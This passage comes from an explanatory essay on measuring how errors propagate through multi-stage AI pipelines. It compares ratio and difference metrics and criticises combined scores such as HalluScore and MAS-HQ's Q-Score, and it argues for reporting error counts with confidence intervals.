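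The same thing happens with real data. In the pipeline that filters comments from scientific reviews, e was 11.0% and the final error was 33.2%. Only about a sixth of the wrong judgements followed a wrong input, yet the ratio of 3.0 suggests that errors tripled as they spread.

Subtracting the first error level from the last is safer than dividing because the difference can't grow without limit. As e approaches zero, the difference approaches q, which is 2 points here, while the ratio approaches infinity. But the difference can also move in the wrong direction, as in the example, where it rises from 0.8 to 1.4 points after the repair.

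*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) uses a difference for models that describe images in several phases. Its accumulation rate is the average rise between consecutive phases in CHAIR, a score based on how many of the objects in a description are absent from the image. Added together, the rises cancel except for the first and last scores, so the measure reduces to

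accumulation rate = (last score − first score) ÷ (number of phases − 1)

Scores between the first and last don't affect the accumulation rate. A description with scores of 10%, 30% and 12% has the same rate as one with 10%, 11% and 12%, although the first contains far more false objects. The paper reports a rate of 0.07% for its own method and 0.35% and 0.40% for two alternatives. The alternatives' rates are five to six times higher, not "approximately seven times higher" as the paper states, and even the correct ratio is sensitive to small changes because it divides by a number close to zero. If the method had lowered its rate to 0.01%, a further improvement of only 0.06 percentage points per phase, the alternatives' rates would be 35 and 40 times higher.

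### Where a ratio still works

A last-to-first ratio is a fair way to compare two second stages that receive the same first-stage outputs. Because e is the same for both pipelines, the one with the lower ratio also has the lower final error. The bakery's owner could therefore use the ratio to choose between two analysts that receive the same extractor's notes, though comparing final errors would lead to the same choice.

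A ratio is also easy to interpret when experimenters plant an error in every run, because it then equals p. When a group of agents runs for many rounds, a growth factor per round is useful because it shows how quickly a false claim could spread through the group, provided that the agents rarely make the same mistake independently.

In other cases, researchers should publish the ratio together with the error levels. Jamshidi and colleagues come close to this by reporting both a ratio of 0.644 and a difference of −0.150 for their three-agent chains. A reader can recover the first score from those two numbers, because it equals the difference divided by the ratio minus one:

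−0.150 ÷ (0.644 − 1) = 0.42

The last score is then 0.42 − 0.15, or 0.27. Neither number would be enough without the other.

### Counting the same error twice

Combining a propagation metric with the task score can count the same error twice. Because no single propagation metric is enough, an evaluator might take the share of final outputs that are right and subtract a penalty for errors that spread. But the task score already includes every error that made a final output wrong, so the penalty counts those errors again.

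The third pipeline from the discussion of final scores, which has a reliable extractor and a weak analyst, shows how this can mislead. Suppose the penalty is the share of runs that go wrong after a wrong input.

| | Final outputs right | Wrong after a wrong input | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 89.2% | 9.0% | 80.2 |
| Pipeline B | 92.4% | 6.0% | 86.4 |
| Third pipeline | 89.2% | 0.9% | 88.3 |

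Pipeline A and the third pipeline deliver the same number of wrong letters, but their combined scores differ by eight points. The third pipeline also ranks above B, which delivers fewer wrong letters than either. An investor who reads a false figure is no better off if the analyst invented it than if the analyst copied it from the extractor.

A penalty is justified when an upstream error does harm that the task score doesn't measure. The extractor's £71,000 might stay in a file that is used for next year's letter, or an agent might order flour before a later stage detects the mistake. Even then, counting the bad records or mistaken orders would be better, because most of the runs in the penalty column above may have caused no such harm.

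### What a single score is good for

The strongest argument for combining measures is that a buyer has to choose one system. Anyone comparing thirty systems on six metrics has to weigh the metrics somehow, and a published formula at least makes the weights visible. A combined score can also reflect how well a system keeps errors from spreading, which a task score from one test may not.

If next year's invoices are harder to read and both extractors are wrong 30% of the time, pipeline A's final error rises to 28.4%, while pipeline B's rises to only 10.4%. An owner who expects harder invoices therefore has a good reason to value B's low p beyond its effect on today's score.

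The owner can express this without a penalty by putting the expected e into the formula for the final error. That formula is also a combined score, but its weights, e and 1 − e, are the shares of wrong and right inputs that the second stage will receive, so nobody has to choose them.

Money can also provide the weights. If each wrong letter costs the bakery £500 to put right, the repair to pipeline A lowers the expected cost of errors from £54 to £32 per letter, so it is worth up to £22 per letter. A firm for which a wrong letter costs £50,000 can repeat the calculation with its own figure, but only if it knows the error rates separately.

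Jamshidi lists costs beside accuracy, which makes such a calculation possible. A single agent cost 0.42 per 100 questions (presumably in dollars) and was 80.0% accurate. Six agents without a defence cost 2.51 and were 81.2% accurate, and six with the defence cost 2.94 and were 86.0% accurate. Compared with the single agent, the undefended group cost an extra 1.74 for each percentage point of accuracy gained, and the defended group an extra 0.42. Because the two measures are separate, readers can decide whether a point is worth that much, which they couldn't do if a formula had already merged them.

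### How weights decide a ranking

For the financial report pipeline, which check scores better can depend on how the formula weights remaining errors and quality. With the handoff checks, 83.8% of the planted errors were gone, compared with 41.6% with the end check, but the end check had the higher quality rating (4.44 against 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5).

Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings are 86.0 for the end check and 73.3 for the handoff checks. If ratings and removed errors count equally, the handoff checks score higher overall, at 78.5 against 63.8. If the rating has a weight of 80%, the end check scores higher, at 77.1 against 75.4. The end check comes out ahead once the rating's weight exceeds about 77%.

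The method of converting the ratings can also change the verdict. If an evaluator divided the ratings by 5 instead, they would become 88.8 and 78.6. With the same 80% weight, the handoff checks would then win, 79.6 to 79.4. Few leaderboard readers would think to ask about the conversion.

A stated weight can also be misleading when systems differ much more on one measure than on another. Ding and colleagues report average scores on text tasks of 68.72 for Qwen3.7-Max and 68.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With full information, the models' persistence ratios were 19% and 12%, respectively. If a combined score gave the task score a weight of 98% and the absence of persistence (100% minus the ratio) a weight of 2%, Gemini would come first. Its seven-point lead on persistence would add 0.14 points, more than the roughly 0.11 it would lose on the tasks. The order would therefore depend on a measure that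 has a weight of only 2% and is based on at most 50 cases.

### HalluScore and its weak correlation

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, proposes a combined score for single answers. The benchmark tests hallucination detectors on 600 answers by four small open models, and its HalluScore multiplies three components:

HalluScore = (1 − error rate)^0.4 × coherence^0.3 × (1 − fabrication rate)^0.3

The error rate is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, and the fabrication rate is the share that can't be traced to any source. Coherence is the average similarity in meaning between the answer's sentences. Because the formula multiplies the components, a very low value on any of them pulls the whole score down.

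The first and last components overlap. If the bakery's invoices come to £61,000, a claim that they come to £71,000 contradicts a fact and has no source, so it lowers both components. In an answer with ten claims, one such claim multiplies the score by 0.93, while a true claim that the model recalled from memory and that no source mentions multiplies it by 0.97. This differs from counting a propagated error twice but has a similar effect, because the actual weight of a false claim is closer to 0.7 than to the stated 0.4.

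Coherence can also outweigh truth. An investor letter might be correct throughout and cover flour prices, a new shop and the pension scheme. Because its topics differ, its coherence might be 0.4, which gives a HalluScore of 0.76. Another letter covers only flour and has a coherence of 0.8. It scores higher, at 0.80, although a fifth of its claims are false and untraceable. With weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the correct letter would score higher, at 0.91 to 0.80.

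Coherence is a particular problem for measuring propagation. When an analyst and a writer build on a false figure, their sentences agree with one another, so an error that spreads widely may raise coherence.

Cherif reports a correlation of 0.103 between HalluScore and answer quality, which was estimated by a program that matched each answer against a reference answer, not by human raters. HalluScore therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in estimated quality.

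Even that correlation may be due to chance. The paper reports it as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test set was 30% of the 600 answers, or 180. If there were no relationship, a sample that size would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six. For a correlation of this size to give p = 0.04, the test set would need roughly 400 answers.

The correlation was also negative at first (−0.208), so higher HalluScores went with worse answers. It became positive after Cherif reversed the scores of detectors that had rated correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated. The reversal may have been reasonable, but the paper doesn't say whether Cherif used the 180 test answers in choosing it, which would have made the test unfair.

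A stronger correlation would not by itself show that the combination is worthwhile. The score would also need to predict quality better than its error rate alone.

### A competition that depends on the price of computing

*The Cost of Knowing*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, adds cost to a hallucination measure in a game called MAS-HQ. Two agents summarise the same news articles and decide which summaries to revise. A detector from Vectara rates how faithful each summary is to its article, from 0 to 1, with higher values better. The final score is

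Q-Score = faithfulness − β × cost

The cost is the sum of four quantities: model calls, tokens, revisions and running time. Each is divided by the larger of the two agents' totals, so an agent that uses more of all four has a cost of 4. The weight β sets how much cost matters.

In one match, both agents used GPT-4o-mini. One produced slightly more faithful summaries, and the other used slightly less of all four resources. The paper states that β was 0.01, but its main results fit only β = 0.1.

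| Weight on cost (β) | More faithful agent | Cheaper agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.913 | 0.910 | More faithful |
| 0.01 (stated) | 0.873 | 0.871 | More faithful |
| 0.1 (fits the published scores) | 0.513 | 0.522 | Cheaper |

The paper names the cheaper agent as the winner and presents this as evidence that the game reveals different winning strategies. With the weight β that the paper states, the other agent would have won. The agents' ranking changes at a β of about 0.026. An appendix still lists the cheaper agent's score as 0.8715, which fits a β of 0.01, so the weight probably changed during the work.

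Chance doesn't explain the result, since the averages barely moved over 100 repeats of the match. The cheaper agent won reliably, but only at that price.

For a version with factual questions, the published scores imply yet another weight, 0.001. The GPT-4o agent that spent more to reach a slightly higher accuracy (38.7% against 38.4%) won, but it would have lost at the weight of 0.1 used for the summaries. The paper's observation that winners in this version invested more in accuracy may therefore reflect the weight β more than the agents' strategies.

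An agent's Q-Score also depends on its opponent. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.522 against a copy of itself and 0.540 against Grok-3-beta, though its faithfulness was almost identical in both matches. Grok took longer, so GPT-4o-mini's running time was a smaller fraction of the total. Scores from different matches therefore can't be put into a common ranking, even though such a ranking was the main reason for wanting a single number.

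Readers can recalculate the results with another weight only because the paper lists faithfulness and each kind of cost separately, alongside the Q-Scores.

### Four counts that replace most of the formulas

If an evaluator can judge a pipeline's outputs right or wrong, the smallest useful report contains e, p, q, the task score, the sample sizes and the uncertainty. Four counts provide most of this. Here is a possible result from 200 runs of pipeline A.

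| | Final output wrong | Final output right |
|---|---|---|
| First stage wrong | 18 | 2 |
| First stage right | 4 | 176 |

The first stage was wrong in 20 of 200 runs, so its error rate, e, is 10%. The final output was wrong in 18 of those 20 runs, so p is 90%, and in 4 of the other 180, so q is 2.2%. The final error rate is therefore 22 in 200, or 11%. From these counts, a reader can calculate either the ratio of the final error rate to the first-stage rate, which is 1.1, or the difference, which is one percentage point. If the first stage sometimes declines to answer, those runs need a separate row.

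The task score belongs in the report because it may give partial credit or measure something other than correctness. If it is a simple success rate, it should equal 100% minus the final error, so readers can use it to check the counts. The counts can't replace survival or persistence ratios, which require tracing individual claims.

Reporting q is as important as reporting p, because a rate is easy to misread without its baseline. Singh and Pawar give a correction rate for planted errors of 54.0% with checks at every handoff and 26.6% with no checks. About half of the apparent corrections might therefore have occurred without the checks.

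Of the three rates, p is usually the least certain, because only runs with a wrong upstream output can be used to estimate it. In the example, there are 20 such runs out of 200. With 18 failures in those 20, the 95% confidence interval for p (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) is 70% to 97%. The interval for q, based on the other 180 runs, is much narrower, at 0.9% to 5.6%.

Improving the first stage makes p harder to estimate because fewer upstream outputs are wrong. If the repaired pipeline A also runs 200 times, only about 10 upstream outputs will be wrong. If nine of those 10 cases end in failure, p could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. An evaluator needs roughly 140 wrong inputs to estimate a p of 90% to within about five points. That takes about 1,400 runs when e is 10% and 14,000 when e is 1%.

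The evaluator measures the final error directly from all 200 runs, so the uncertainty in p hardly affects that estimate for the same kind of work. The uncertainty matters when someone uses p to predict the final error under other conditions. If harder invoices raised e to 30%, about 22% of letters would be wrong with a p of 70%, and about 31% with a p of 97%.

Planting errors is the easiest way to get more wrong inputs. Using 346 altered figures, Singh and Pawar estimated that their handoff checks caught 76.9% of planted errors, with an interval from 72.3% to 81.2%. This interval is about nine points wide, compared with 27 for the 20 natural errors. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the interval is about as wide as it would be for 346 unrelated figures, but each report contained two or three that passed through the same text. Since planted and natural errors can behave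 differently, an evaluator who has a p for each should publish both values side by side, with the number of cases for each.
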